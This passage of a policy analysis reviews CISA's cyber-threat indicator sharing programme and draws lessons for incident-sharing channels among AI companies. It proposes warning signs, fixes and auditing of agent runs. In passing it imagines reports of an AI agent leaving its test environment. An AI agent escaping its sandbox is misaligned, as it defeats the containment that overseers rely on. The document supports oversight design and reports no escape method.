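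The scores are more useful for tracking how a company's promises change over time. In February 2025, xAI's framework committed the company to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances. By August, the framework said only that the company "may" do so, and xAI's score for sharing fell. But sharing makes up only about 0.4% of the assessment's overall grade, so a company could stop promising to share anything and barely move in the ranking.

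### A decade of sharing cyber threats

Cybersecurity has a longer record. In 2016 CISA set up Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that lets companies and agencies exchange indicators (technical traces of an attack, such as a malicious internet address). The table uses figures from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department.

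| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The service's apparent near-recovery in the last column, for 2024, depended on a single cybersecurity company that joined that March. The company supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Without it, the total would have been about 1.5 million. The collapse in 2022 had a similar cause, when one federal agency that had been sharing about 9 million indicators stopped.

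Cost figures can mislead in the same way. The service costs about $1 million a month to run. At that rate, each indicator cost about $11 in 2023 and just over $1 in 2024, but almost all of that drop came from one new member.

The inspectors blamed part of the decline on CISA's failure to recruit and keep participants, as FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* also reported. In the same 2024 review, they criticised the lack of information on the programme's funding, according to The Record.

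Quality was a problem even when participation was at its peak. Inspectors for the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) spoke to eight participants about the service in 2019 and 2020. They heard that most indicators came with too little context to decide what to do. Some were false alarms about harmless addresses, which could lead a recipient to block legitimate traffic. CISA said it had increased the number of indicators by 162% in a year, but the inspectors couldn't confirm this. CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases, and the dashboard that produced such counts had closed in 2018 for lack of staff.

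CISA upgraded the system in March 2022, adding fields for context and a score for how far other sources supported an indicator, but participation kept falling the next year. By 2025, CISA officials were telling the DHS Office of Inspector General that the volume bothered participants less than the difficulty of finding what was relevant to their own sector. This supports the Forum's warning about information that arrives without context or priorities, and suggests that good labels may matter more than sending fewer messages.

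The inspectors also asked 135 participants what they thought of the service. Ten replied, all private companies, and the participants interviewed called it useful. This is weak evidence because companies that get little from a service have less reason to answer questions about it.

The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) is much more positive. Inspectors from seven departments and offices, including DHS, found that sharing had improved over 2023 and 2024, and they made no recommendations. The two findings are compatible because the law required the inspectors to check things like whether agencies had adequate policies, classified information properly and shared it on time, but not how many attacks the sharing had prevented. An AI law that copied this list could lead to equally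 positive reports about a channel that nobody was using.

Industry groups tend to advertise volume too. *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* (Brown, 2026) reports that the security firm Trinity Cyber sends several thousand indicators a week to the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members exchange such data. Brown works for Trinity Cyber, and the Alliance published the article. The figure shows that the firm is active, but not whether its indicators helped anyone stop an attack.

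### What carries over to AI

The strongest lesson for AI is that a channel can depend on a few contributors. If one participant could supply more than four fifths of the indicators in a network of 105, a channel with six members is even more exposed to this risk. The Forum should at least tell its members how contributions are distributed among them.

The 2015 Act gave legal protection to companies that shared indicators, yet more than half the participants left while it was in force. Such protection may still be necessary, but it wasn't enough to keep them. Companies also need to get something useful back, and someone has to pay for the staff who make it useful.

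Other lessons apply less well to AI channels. A computer can compare a million internet addresses with a company's traffic, but an engineer has to read an account of why an agent left its test environment. AI channels will probably carry far fewer messages, so staff can read each one and ask the sender for missing details. They can also ask each recipient what it did with a report while people still remember, instead of surveying 135 participants later and hearing from ten.

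In 2023, CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators and defensive measures with a small group of critical infrastructure companies. It stopped in 2024 because it decided that the results didn't justify the technology and staff involved. An AI channel should have a set date on which its members decide whether to continue it, using figures they agreed to collect at the start.

### Signs of trouble

| Sign | Likely cause | Repair |
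|---|---|---|
| Reports increase but actions don't | Too few staff, or too many trivial reports | Have someone independent read a sample of unused reports, then hire staff or narrow the scope |
| Notices wait days for a reader | No named recipient | Name a duty officer and send surprise test notices |
| Recipients keep asking the same questions | Reports lack context | Add the missing field to the form |
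| One participant sends most of the material | The others lack time, or get little back | Help them write reports, and tell them what their reports changed |
| Journalists or victims keep finding incidents first | Poor monitoring or concealment | Check when the company first had the facts, then fix its monitoring or penalise the delay |
| A failure recurs at a company that received the warning | A vague lesson, or nobody responsible for applying it | Rewrite the lesson as an instruction and ask each company what it changed |
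| Participants leave | The channel costs them more than it gives them | Interview them as they go |
| The operator can't reproduce its own figures | Poor records | Give every report a number and let an outsider audit the counts |

Some signs of a failing channel can have two causes that need opposite fixes. For example, reports may go unused because they are trivial or because the analysts are overworked. Hiring more analysts wastes money in the first case, and narrowing the scope in the second throws away warnings that somebody should have read. It helps to read twenty or thirty of the reports before choosing a fix.

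A company that reports nothing for six months may have had no problems, may not have looked for any, or may have decided to keep quiet. The channel's operator could ask every member to state each quarter how many agent runs it searched and how, even when it has nothing to report. An outside auditor could check the answer against the company's logs.
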